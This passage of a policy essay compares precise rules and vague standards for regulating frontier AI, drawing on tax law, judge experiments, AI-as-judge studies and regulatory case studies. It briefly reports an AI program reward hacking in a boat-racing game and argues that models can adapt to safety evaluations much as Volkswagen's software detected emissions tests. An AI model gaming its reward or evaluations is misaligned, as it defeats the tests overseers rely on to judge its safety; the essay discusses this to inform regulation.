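### How rare cases become common

Leaving rare cases out of a rule makes sense if they will stay rare. Weisbach, who later co-developed the private-cost model, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that in tax law they often don't, because taxpayers read the rules first and then arrange their transactions. A gap that affects few transactions when the legislature writes the rule can soon affect a great many. Levmore's reply, *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), summed up the danger as the uncommon becoming common.

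Loophole-seeking can change how often an exemption is used. Suppose a rule requires $3 million of testing for each new AI model but exempts minor updates, which made up only 5 of the 100 releases in the year before enactment. If a developer can present a new model as a string of updates for $0.5 million, it saves $2.5 million each time. The legislature planned for five exempt releases a year but may get sixty. It should have estimated the number of exempt releases with the rule in force.

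Adding detail to the rule might close this gap but create another. Weisbach therefore defended broad anti-abuse clauses, which let tax authorities disregard the form of a transaction and tax its substance. A similar clause in AI law might treat a series of updates as a new model if the developer's main purpose was to avoid testing. Such a clause is a standard that protects a rule, so the rule can stay fairly simple.

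Anti-abuse clauses usually let the government, but not the taxpayer, look past the form of a transaction. Levmore saw nothing suspicious in this asymmetry and compared it to an airline that gives away a late passenger's seat but owes the passenger nothing when the plane is late. He thought most taxpayers would not be willing to pay the higher tax rates that a symmetrical arrangement would require.

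A more serious worry is that broad clauses make the law less predictable for companies that aren't trying to cheat. *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, by Baker and Raskolnikov, explains why companies dislike this so much. According to their 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the harm arises when regulators are more likely to act against larger violations. A company then gains nothing if it turns out to have done far more than the law required, but faces a greater risk of enforcement if it turns out to have fallen short. Baker and Raskolnikov are therefore unsurprised that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear.

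How much an anti-abuse clause reduces predictability depends on how many honest decisions it puts in doubt. In the earlier example of 180 releases, a testing rule saved developers $54 million in advice. A clause that made one release in ten doubtful would cost them $5.4 million, a modest price for closing the gaps. A clause loose enough to cast doubt on every release would cost the whole $54 million. Lawmakers can limit the damage with a safe harbour, which describes conduct that certainly complies. For example, the statute could guarantee that the clause will not apply to a developer that runs the full tests on every release, including updates.

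Levmore also suggested a way to discourage loophole-seeking without giving officials discretion after people have acted. Under "double blind" lawmaking, the government fixes a rule in advance but keeps part of it secret. It might announce that some holding period between three months and five years qualifies an asset for favourable tax treatment, and reveal the exact period after the tax year ends. Because the period is secret but already fixed, taxpayers can't aim for it and the government can't change it to suit itself. An AI regulator could do something similar by choosing its tests before developers finish their models and disclosing only some of the tests. Developers would lose some predictability, but they could still plan if they knew what kinds of danger the tests covered.

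Levmore wondered, though, whether loophole-seeking does enough harm to justify such devices. If it seems unlikely that withholding information from taxpayers would improve matters, then perhaps their manoeuvres are merely annoying. This is easier to believe of tax, where someone else keeps much of the money the treasury loses, than of AI safety, where a developer that evades a useful test exposes the public to a more dangerous model.

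### Proxies that stop working

Many rules regulate something measurable as a proxy for what lawmakers care about. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock call it "governance misspecification" when such a proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. They borrowed the idea from AI research. In a 2016 example, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses and hitting other boats, without finishing the race.

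In some legal cases, people deliberately exploited the proxy a rule relied on. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade the superpowers from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they were never technically "in orbit". After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply with the limits and sold the new versions there.

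Other proxies failed without anyone trying to evade them. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 for digital tape recorders, which it expected to become common, and left out recordings stored on computer drives. The tape recorders never caught on, and the law was obsolete within six years. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, an appeals court held that the Act did not apply because the device copied music from a computer. American export controls on supercomputers became over-inclusive instead. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that officials had raised the threshold to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could also link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The controls hindered American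 sales of machines that foreigners could easily replace.

An anti-abuse clause might have dealt with the missiles and the chips. It would not have fixed the recording law, which had to be rewritten because MP3 players were a new technology, not tape recorders disguised to evade it. Loophole-seeking and technological drift both leave a rule out of line with its purpose, but they call for different remedies.

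Vague wording can also fail in this way. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization". Read literally, that covers breaking a website's terms of service or checking social media at work against company policy. Prosecutors charged people on such grounds before the courts narrowed the law.

Winter and Bullock recommend stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and giving agencies the power to update it quickly. They admit there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. They also chose their cases as examples of failure, so the cases can't show how often rules fail. The chip controls show what quick updating can look like. The US Commerce Department waived the normal 30-day wait and brought its corrected rule into force less than a week after announcing it, but it announced the correction a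 year after the original controls.

Safety tests for AI are proxies too, and developers may train models to pass them without making the models safer. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that AI makes this old problem worse, because a model can adapt to its evaluation without anyone instructing it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program cars to behave differently during emissions tests. The article recommends several measures that capture different things, and sunset clauses that cancel a test unless somebody shows that it still works. If the article is right about how quickly tests stop working, a statute that names particular tests will become obsolete sooner than its drafters expect.

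### Lobbying over specific rules

Oliver Wendell Holmes told of a Vermont justice of the peace who heard a suit against a farmer for breaking a churn. The justice found nothing about churns in the statutes and ruled for the farmer. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, use the story to introduce the choice between general and specific laws, which lawmakers face in addition to the choice between rules and standards. A general law covers many activities, such as all damage to property, and a specific law covers one, such as damage to churns. A law can be both general and a rule, as with a single speed limit for every divided highway.

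In the model, each person carries on one risky activity and bears the whole cost of taking care in it, while everyone shares the benefit. The lawmaker knows neither the costs nor the benefits and naively believes whoever lobbies. If every activity has its own rule, each person lobbies for less care in their own activity. Nobody lobbies for more care in other people's activities, because lobbying is expensive and those activities matter less to them, so the requirements end up biased towards too little care. A single rule for all activities reduces this bias, because anyone who lobbies to weaken it also weakens their own protection from everyone else's activities.

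Let one unit of care bring a total benefit of 1 and cost *c*, which varies between activities, and write *c̄* for the average cost. When there are very many activities, the advantage of a single rule per person, leaving aside what people spend on lobbying, approaches

*c̄* × (1 − *c̄*) − var(*c*),

where var(*c*) is the variance, a measure of how widely costs differ. If care costs 0.5 in every activity, the single rule is better by 0.25. If it costs 0.2 in three-quarters of activities and 1.4 in the rest, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.27, and separate rules come out slightly ahead. They do better because they relax the requirement where care costs more than it is worth. People also spend less on lobbying under the single rule, which could tip so close a comparison back in its favour.

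On this reasoning, a statute that applies only to frontier developers will attract intense lobbying from the companies with most at stake and much less from the people it protects. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues on broader grounds against responding to rapid technological change, including AI, with new prescriptive law. The main reply, which follows from the same formula, is that if the cost of preventing harm from frontier AI is very different from the cost in other industries, the variance is large and one law for all of them will fit AI badly. A single rule for every AI developer would do little to moderate the lobbying, since the developers would mostly want the same thing from it.

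A general standard such as reasonable care does not eliminate the problem either. Mahoney and Sanchirico acknowledge that judges may interpret it differently for different activities, and that companies will then spend on litigation much as they would have on lobbying.

### Few developers, large legal teams and an expert advantage

The models of hidden costs and lobbying differ on whether companies can manipulate a rule. In Kotowski and colleagues' model, the regulator writes a rule from what it already believes, so a company cannot influence the rule by posturing, which they count as an advantage of rules. Mahoney and Sanchirico assume that the regulator's beliefs came from companies. The lobbying model is probably more realistic here, because frontier developers know more than any legislature about what safety measures cost and how well they work. Developers can influence a rule through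 what they tell lawmakers, and a standard through what they do before regulators decide what the standard requires.

A regulator with its own experts is less vulnerable to both. The European Commission appointed independent AI experts to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, according to the experts' statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Such experts can recognise implausible claims about costs, although developers still have an advantage because much of the evidence is inside their companies.

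Weisbach wanted some vagueness in order to deter loophole-seeking, but Calfee and Craswell's analysis suggests that it may distort everyone else's behaviour. Because frontier developers have large legal teams, they can get advice on a standard fairly cheaply, which weakens the case for having a rule at all. They can also find the gaps in a rule cheaply, which strengthens the case for backing any rule with an anti-abuse clause. They can't remove uncertainty about what judges will decide, though, so even the best-advised developer benefits from a safe harbour.

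The small number of developers matters most where mistakes are expensive to reverse. A regulator loses little by starting with a standard for incident reporting, because it can see how companies report and easily ask them to change their procedures later. If it takes the same approach to protecting model weights, each company may build its data centres around weak security, and rebuilding them might cost more than the regulator could reasonably demand.

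## What experiments show about behaviour under precise and vague law

The economic models mostly assume that companies and courts estimate probabilities without bias. Psychologists have found many situations in which people don't, and in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, the law professor Korobkin (2000) worked out what these findings imply for rules and standards. Other researchers have tested how finance executives, federal judges and language models respond to precise and vague requirements.

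### Self-serving readings and hindsight

People tend to interpret ambiguous information in their own favour, which psychologists call self-serving bias. In experiments that Korobkin describes, participants playing the plaintiff or the defendant read the same description of a lawsuit and thought the facts favoured their own side. Korobkin expects drivers facing a ban on unreasonable speed to conclude that their own speed is reasonable. A developer with a release date to meet could easily conclude that its testing is "adequate", but a law that names the tests leaves less room for this.

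The bias weakens Calfee and Craswell's prediction that a mildly vague duty makes companies overcautious. In the earlier example with clustered courts, the developer paid $1 million for an extra week of testing. Suppose it wrongly believes that its chance of liability is only 10% and that the extra week would reduce it to 5%. Expected damages then seem to fall by only $0.6 million, from $1.1 million to $0.5 million, so the developer skips the week. Korobkin points out that this effect can be an advantage of standards if lawmakers mainly fear discouraging useful conduct. It is a drawback if they mainly fear a catastrophe.

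Self-serving bias should also lead to more trials. In the usual economic account, a dispute goes to trial only if the plaintiff expects to win more than the defendant expects to pay, by more than their combined legal costs. For example, if a claim is for $10 million, combined costs are $2 million, and the plaintiff sees a 65% chance of winning while the defendant puts it at 40%, their expectations differ by $2.5 million and they go to court. If both are pessimistic instead, they settle easily. Disagreements would be equally likely to take either form without bias, but bias usually makes both sides optimistic, so more of their disagreements end in court. This adds to the enforcement costs of a standard in Kaplow's model.

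Courts are also prone to hindsight bias, in which people who know that something happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Korobkin cites many experiments in which participants who were told the outcome, then asked what they would have predicted, gave it a higher probability than participants who were not told. A court that judges a developer's precautions after an accident may therefore see a danger that few people would have noticed before release. It would then find too many defendants careless under a standard. Hindsight affects the decision much less under a rule that names the required tests.

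These two biases do not cancel out. A developer may honestly consider its testing adequate before release, and a court may consider it plainly inadequate after an accident. A harsh ruling comes too late to improve that release, and it will improve later ones only if other developers believe it applies to them.

Korobkin suggests hiding the outcome from whoever decides what was reasonable, which would be difficult after a publicised AI accident. He also suggests judging conduct by industry practice, which is easier to look up and less open to hindsight bias than a weighing of costs and benefits. But with so few frontier developers, this would give each of them an incentive to keep its practices modest, as in Kotowski and colleagues' model.

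### Limits that become targets

Precise law has a different weakness, which is that it can encourage people to go right up to the limit. Korobkin imagines an ordinance that forbids noise above 100 decibels in residential areas after 10 p.m. Economists would expect a selfish neighbour to play a stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, even if closing the window would be no trouble. Korobkin adds that considerate neighbours may do the same, because people like to meet their community's expectations and may infer from the limit that 99 decibels is acceptable. The limit still persuades some people to turn the volume down.

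Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, tested experimentally whether social norms change how rules and standards affect compliance. Rules and standards had similar effects when participants had no information about the norms, but different effects when they did. This supports Korobkin's general idea that the choice between rules and standards affects behaviour partly through norms, but it does not show that either is better. Frontier developers are more like the participants who had the information, since they publish their safety frameworks and can read each other's.

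The experiments most relevant to regulated companies come from accounting. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers made reporting decisions under a more or less precise requirement. (Accountants call all their requirements "standards", however precise, so "requirement" is clearer here.) The experiments tested whether the officers reported aggressively, meaning in a way that flattered the company's results.

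Officers who applied the less precise requirement were less likely to report aggressively, and they agreed with each other more. Both results are surprising. Korobkin's account of self-serving bias suggests that officers would exploit a vague requirement, and one would expect a precise requirement to produce more agreement.

American accounting rules long treated a lease as a purchase if it ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life, so a company that wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet could sign a lease for 74%. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* cites earlier research in which managers arranged transactions to avoid rules in much the same way. An executive who stays just inside a precise limit can point to the number, while one who stretches a vague requirement has to persuade the auditors that the accounts reflect economic reality.

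Precise rules can also leave room for self-deception. *The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives* applies the psychological theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people reason towards the conclusion that benefits them. It predicts that executives can use both precise rules and ambiguous information to reason this way. A statute on AI testing, for example, could set a precise pass mark for a biological-risk test but let the developer decide how hard to try to get dangerous answers from the model. The developer could then pass by making little effort.

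Agoglia and colleagues also found that, under the more precise requirement, officers were less aggressive when the company had a strong audit committee, the part of the board that supervises financial reporting. An outside auditor, such as the one Illinois requires, might similarly restrain an AI developer that tries to get as close as it can to a rule's limit, but probably only if the auditor could question the developer's choices as well as check that it stayed within the limit.

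The accounting result and the self-serving bias can both hold if behaviour depends on who will challenge a convenient reading of the standard, and how soon. Drivers can believe for years that their speed is reasonable, while a finance chief has to defend the accounts every year. If so, a vague duty to test AI models adequately should work better when a knowledgeable reviewer reads the test reports around the time of release than when the only check is a lawsuit after an accident.

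### Individuals and companies

Most participants in such experiments decide alone and risk little, whereas a frontier developer is an organisation with lawyers, competitors and a regulator that it will deal with again. These differences can affect behaviour in opposing ways, so the results cannot simply be applied to developers.

Lawyers will probably correct some of the self-serving readings an untrained person would make. They also have months to look for ways to exploit a precise rule, while a participant in an experiment has perhaps an hour. Experiments may therefore overstate careless breaches of vague duties and understate deliberate exploitation of precise ones.

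Competition can make a company less careful than any of its employees would be alone. A safety team willing to spend another month on tests may have to stop if a rival is about to release a similar model. A participant who reads a one-page scenario does not feel that pressure. Dealing repeatedly with the same regulator can make a company more careful, because an official who feels misled about one model can examine the next much more closely.

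The finance chiefs are the closest match to decision-makers at AI developers, because they are senior professionals who deal with auditors and regulators. But their decisions in the experiments were hypothetical, so an aggressive choice could not earn them a bonus or lead to an investigation. The experiments are better evidence of how a law can go wrong than of how often companies would break it, and a legislature could not use them to estimate compliance.

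### How judges apply each form

The economic models also rest on assumptions about the people who apply the law. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave each of 61 US federal judges realistic materials for a fictitious car accident case and 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied.

Judges whose court was in Wyoming had to follow a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. Those in South Dakota had to apply a standard, under which the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute governs. The experiment also varied where the accident happened, which state was home to both parties, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. Klerman and Spamann registered the design in advance.

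In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, about 77% of the judges under the rule reached the result that the law called for, compared with less than 50% under the standard. Each group had only about 30 judges, and Klerman and Spamann concluded that they had at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, or even that the law mattered at all. They found no effect of sympathy.

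The judges given the standard often followed the older rule instead, applying the law of the place where the accident happened. They seem to have replaced an open-ended inquiry with a simple answer that many lawyers already knew. Courts applying a duty of reasonable AI testing might likewise rely on a familiar benchmark, such as the EU Code. The benchmark's drafters would then largely decide what the duty required.

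### Language models as judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have repeated two experiments on federal judges with language models in place of the judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), they used a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 judges had already decided. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. OpenAI's GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. The human judges had responded to sympathy, though only at the margins according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

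In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran then gave Klerman and Spamann's accident case to AI models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally expected answer every time, under both the rule and the standard, although some other models did not. The judges scored much lower, but some of their "errors" may have been legitimate uses of the discretion that a standard gives them. The case also had an expected answer even under the standard, which a duty of reasonable care in testing a new kind of AI model would often lack.

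In the lecture, Posner had reservations about the models' consistency. He said that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He also doubted that the reasons a model gives are what actually caused its decisions. This matters particularly for standards, because companies learn what a standard requires largely from the reasons in earlier rulings. If a model's reasons did not explain its decision, they would be a poor guide to the next one.

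In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied cases where the legal rule and a fair result conflict. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The humans balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

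So whoever writes the instructions for such a system has a good deal of control over whether it treats a law as a rule or a standard. *The Generative Reasonable Person*, a paper on using language models to study what counts as reasonable, also warns that the models' answers can depend on the wording of the prompt.

The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments varied far less in their decisions than people did. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports the same pattern in sentencing, where judges usually have wide discretion. It compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases, and the models' sentences differed significantly less than the judges' did. If courts' views of adequate care varied as little, developers would be less tempted to gamble on getting a lenient judge.

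*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, draws on 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One records what the court decided, one applies the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one relies on legal grounds that the record does not support. Seven models then decided 128 of the cases, and the researchers checked which of the three judgments each outcome most resembled. The table converts their percentages into numbers of cases.

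| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the mechanical judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The first four are commercial models, and the other three are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tu and colleagues conclude that commercial models err towards the statute's default outcome and open-weight models towards unsupported grounds. The conclusion about commercial models rests on very few mistakes. GPT-5.6 made only eight, and Gemini's twelve were split almost evenly between the two kinds. Qwen and Gemma also made more mechanical mistakes than any commercial model, so the main difference is that the commercial models rarely decided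 a case on unsupported grounds.

These results are more encouraging than Katz and Zamir's. The commercial models usually came close to what a court had decided after weighing the circumstances, at least when the file contained the evidence, the statutes and comparable precedents. A regulator judging an unfamiliar AI safety method would have few such precedents to supply. The comparison also covers only outcomes, so a model could reach a sentence close to the court's for poor reasons.

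Different AI models can disagree even when each is consistent. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when there was a better opportunity and the other side could be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A developer might similarly ask whether it may run a risk as long as it can pay for the damage. If courts or regulators relied on such systems to interpret a vague duty, the developer could predict the answer only if it knew which model they would use.

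## What happened in other regulated industries

Unlike laboratory studies, regulated industries provide evidence of what people do when they face real penalties for misjudging a law. But that evidence is scarce, and it is harder to interpret because governments don't assign laws at random. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches*, a 2018 research paper for the UK government, found little work that systematically compares the two approaches, and noted that regulators rarely use either in a pure form.

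### Nursing homes

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) concluded that Australian nursing-home inspectors, who worked under a vague law, were much more consistent than American inspectors, who worked under precise rules. One would expect the opposite, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite were at first embarrassed by how vague Australia's law was when they began comparing the two countries in 1987.

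Australia adopted 31 broad standards in 1987. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a homelike environment. The United States had more than 500 federal requirements by 1986, and many states added their own, so most American inspectors were supposed to check over a thousand.

To measure agreement between inspectors in Australia, an experienced nurse inspected a sample of 50 nursing homes at the same time as the official team. The nurse and the team independently rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. On the standard for a homelike environment, which sounds very subjective, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after discussing their reasons. Their total scores for each home had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

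The American results look far worse. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams inspected the same 20 homes about a month apart and reported 437 violations, only 8% of which appeared on both teams' lists. In Tennessee, a second team arrived a day after the first, repeated only a quarter of the first team's citations and found twice as many violations overall. Agreement was highest in 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where two teams visited at the same time and 58% of the violations appeared on both lists.

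These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the two countries' studies measured different things. The Australian figures count every rating, including agreement that a home met a standard, while the American figures count only violations. Suppose two American teams each check 500 rules and cite 20 violations, of which five are the same. Each team confirmed only a quarter of the other's citations, but they gave the same rating on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%. Standards that nearly every home met don't explain the Australian result, though. Fewer than half the homes passed on 12 of the 31 standards, and the raters agreed about failures as often as about passes. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that their hypothesis may be wrong, but what they saw at 103 inspections in the two countries made them doubt that it is.

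The American inspectors could not keep hundreds of rules in mind during those inspections. They typically noticed a problem, searched for a rule to cite, and ticked the remaining rules as met without considering them. Habit and professional background influenced which rules they noticed, so a team with a pharmacist found pharmacy violations. One team thought the food in a home was so bad that a proper investigation would take more time than the team had. It marked every dietary rule as met and left the problem for a dietician, who came two weeks later and found many violations. The long list of rules also gave inspectors more discretion, since they could cite the same problem under a minor rule, a serious one or both.

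Detailed inspection procedures also caused problems. In New York, one inspector followed the procedure and judged the treatment of a bedsore from the patient's records, while another watched the treatment and found it inadequate. The evaluators blamed the second inspector for the disagreement. Managers also learned what inspectors would count, and one told the researchers that a home could achieve "paper compliance without real compliance".

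Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss each one, and they had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. Almost all the managers had taken a course on the standards, which probably helped everyone read the vague words the same way. However, Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected serious inconsistency between states, which their study did not test.

The study is better evidence against having too many requirements than against precision. Australia's law was vaguer and much shorter, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of vagueness and length. American drafters had often split one vague requirement into three that were still vague. In Kaplow's terms, the American law was more complex without settling much more in advance. A law with 31 precise rules might have produced at least as much agreement as the Australian one.

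Agreement between inspectors also doesn't show that they are right. American inspectors checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that the initial Australian inspections consistently missed. Similarly, two auditors could agree that an AI developer's safety framework looks adequate because neither has tested the model.

### Montana's speed law

Montana had a real law similar to Kaplow's example of a ban on excessive speed. When the federal government dropped its national speed limit in December 1995, the state returned to a 1955 law that set no numerical limit for daytime driving. Drivers had to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account factors such as the traffic, their brakes, the width of the road and the view ahead. A numerical limit still applied at night.

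*State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko*, decided by the Montana Supreme Court in 1998, concerned a man who drove at 85 miles per hour on a dry, nearly empty road on a Sunday morning in March 1996. He was 50, had never had an accident, and was driving a nearly new sports car with a patrol officer following him. But the road was narrow, with hills, curves and bumps caused by frost. The officer considered 85 unreasonable but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable.

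At the hearing, the judges asked the state's Attorney General how fast a person could legally drive a new car on a clear, dry interstate. The Attorney General could not give a number and said it would depend on the location and ultimately on the officer's discretion. The state had given its roughly 190 patrol officers no guidelines on what speed was too fast. The court held, by four votes to three, that the speed provision was too vague to support a criminal conviction. It objected that the statute listed factors without weighting them, the same defect that Diver had found in such lists. It also observed that working out a safe speed requires calculating sight and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before they put up a sign.

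The Chief Justice, in dissent, replied that drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years, but a federal speed limit had applied for about half of that time, which weakens the argument. Two other dissenters thought that 85 mph was plainly too fast for that road, so the driver could not complain that the law was unclear in other cases.

Traffic data suggest that most drivers had a rough idea of what speed was reasonable. The Montana Legislative Audit Division's *Speed Limit Analysis Update* (1999) reports that the average speed on rural interstates rose from 64.5 miles per hour in the last fiscal year before the change to 68.9 in 1998, when 85% of vehicles were travelling at 79.4 or less. These figures include night driving, so daytime speeds were probably somewhat higher. Still, the recorded speeds are close to what one would expect under a limit of 75, which seven of the eleven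 nearby states in the auditors' comparison had by late June 1996. The vague law seems to have been a problem mainly for people who wanted to drive unusually fast and could not find out what speed would be illegal.

It is less clear whether the law caused more deaths. Montana's death rate rose from 2.12 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1996 to 2.82 in 1997, the highest of the twelve states that the auditors compared. But 33 of the 46 additional fatal accidents in 1997 happened at night, when there was a numerical limit, and only 11 were on roads without a posted limit in effect. On those roads, the share of fatal accidents involving speed rose from about a third to nearly half, matching the share on roads with a posted limit. A one-year increase in a state with about 200 road deaths a year is also weak evidence that the law was responsible.

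The legislature responded by combining the two forms. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1999) set a limit of 75 mph on rural interstates and 70 mph by day on most other roads, and kept a duty to drive more slowly when conditions require it. It also settled the question the Attorney General could not answer by creating a safe harbour, under which a speed within the limit is lawful when there is no special hazard. The new limits took effect in May 1999, according to the Associated Press' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*, in which a state official said the old law had attracted people who wanted to see how fast their cars could go.

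The court's decision doesn't imply that a duty of reasonable care for AI developers would be invalid. American courts generally tolerate more vagueness in laws that impose civil penalties or regulate businesses, which can take legal advice and ask the regulator what it expects. A developer can do both before a release, while a driver has to decide on the road. But if an AI regulator could not name any set of tests that would be enough for an ordinary new model, developers would be in much the same position as Montana's drivers.

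### Volkswagen's emissions tests

American law on car emissions left very little to judgement. Manufacturers had to certify that their vehicles met federal limits, and every vehicle sold needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The agency decided whether to issue a certificate based on a published laboratory procedure.

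Volkswagen installed software that detected the federal emissions test by checking whether the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure matched the test conditions, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The cars turned their emission controls on fully only during the test. On the road, they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reported that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

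Volkswagen broke the law, unlike Nvidia, which redesigned its chips to fit the export limits. The Clean Air Act's ban on "defeat devices" works much like the anti-abuse clauses Weisbach wanted in tax law, because it covers cars that pass the test while defeating its purpose. The ban did not deter Volkswagen, whose affected models went back to 2009, but it allowed the authorities to act as soon as they discovered the software, without first changing the law.

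Regulators discovered Volkswagen's Clean Air Act violations because researchers had measured the cars' emissions in ordinary driving. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, who worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. Their 2014 analysis raised questions about those emissions, and the regulators then investigated.

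A vaguer limit would not have helped, because Volkswagen exploited the predictability of the test. If the law had required "reasonably low" emissions and officials had judged this from the same laboratory test, the same software would have fooled them. A regulator can instead keep the limit precise and vary how it measures compliance. The EPA did this in September 2015, when it told manufacturers that it might also test cars under other driving conditions. This resembles Levmore's idea of keeping part of a rule secret, since manufacturers still know how much pollution is allowed but can no longer be sure when a car is being tested.

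### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed the first commercial nuclear plants in the United States, knew more about reactors than the electricity companies that wanted to buy them. AI regulators lack this advantage. The federal government had developed the technology itself and kept a monopoly on reactors until 1954, when Congress allowed companies to own them. The commission also ran the research programme behind the first commercial plants, so it could write detailed technical requirements without depending on the electricity companies for information. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over licensing in 1975.

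Fire protection shows both what precise rules achieved and where they fitted badly. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that damaged the cables of several safety systems. The NRC responded in 1980 with a rule for existing plants. If either of two sets of cables could be used to shut down the reactor, the operator had to separate them with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours, or choose one of a few alternatives. One was to keep the cables 20 feet apart with nothing combustible between them and install fire detectors and automatic extinguishers.

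The rule was easy to check with a tape measure. But American plants differed a good deal in layout, and many had been designed before the rule existed. Operators asked for exemptions where they thought another approach would be equally safe, and the NRC granted hundreds of them. As the economic model predicts, applying a single rule to very different facilities led to the cost of handling exemptions one by one.

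Since 2004 the NRC has let operators choose a "risk-informed" alternative, under which they analyse how likely fires are to damage the reactor core and concentrate on the dangerous ones. It had already moved in this direction in 1991, when it adopted a maintenance rule that requires operators to set performance goals for important equipment and act when the equipment falls short. These provisions leave more to the operator's judgement, but the operator has to support that judgement with calculations that NRC engineers can check.

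Such calculations became possible because engineers had learned to estimate the probability of reactor accidents. Earlier rules, though precise and written by experts, had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. An official study in 1975 found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger, and the accident at Three Mile Island four years later involved a stuck valve and confused operators.

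The new approach's effect on safety and efficiency is difficult to measure. American plants produced about two-thirds of their maximum output in 1990 and around 90% by the early 2000s, but output is a poor measure of safety, and much else changed in those years. The industry had set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island, larger companies were buying up plants, and everyone had more experience. Severe accidents are also too rare for a useful comparison of their rates before and after the change.

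In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend almost the reverse order for AI, starting mostly with general principles and probably adding more specific rules over time. This is partly because they assume AI regulators have limited expertise and access to information. The nuclear case is consistent with this advice if the regulator's knowledge is what matters. The Atomic Energy Commission could begin with rules because it understood reactors, and the NRC could relax some of them because it could check an operator's risk analysis. An AI regulator that copied the NRC's present approach without comparable engineers would have to accept developers' calculations on trust.

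### UK financial supervision

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) promoted "principles-based regulation" as an alternative to long rulebooks. Its eleven Principles for Businesses included duties to maintain adequate financial resources and to treat customers fairly. The FSA also had thousands of pages of detailed rules, which it hoped to cut back.

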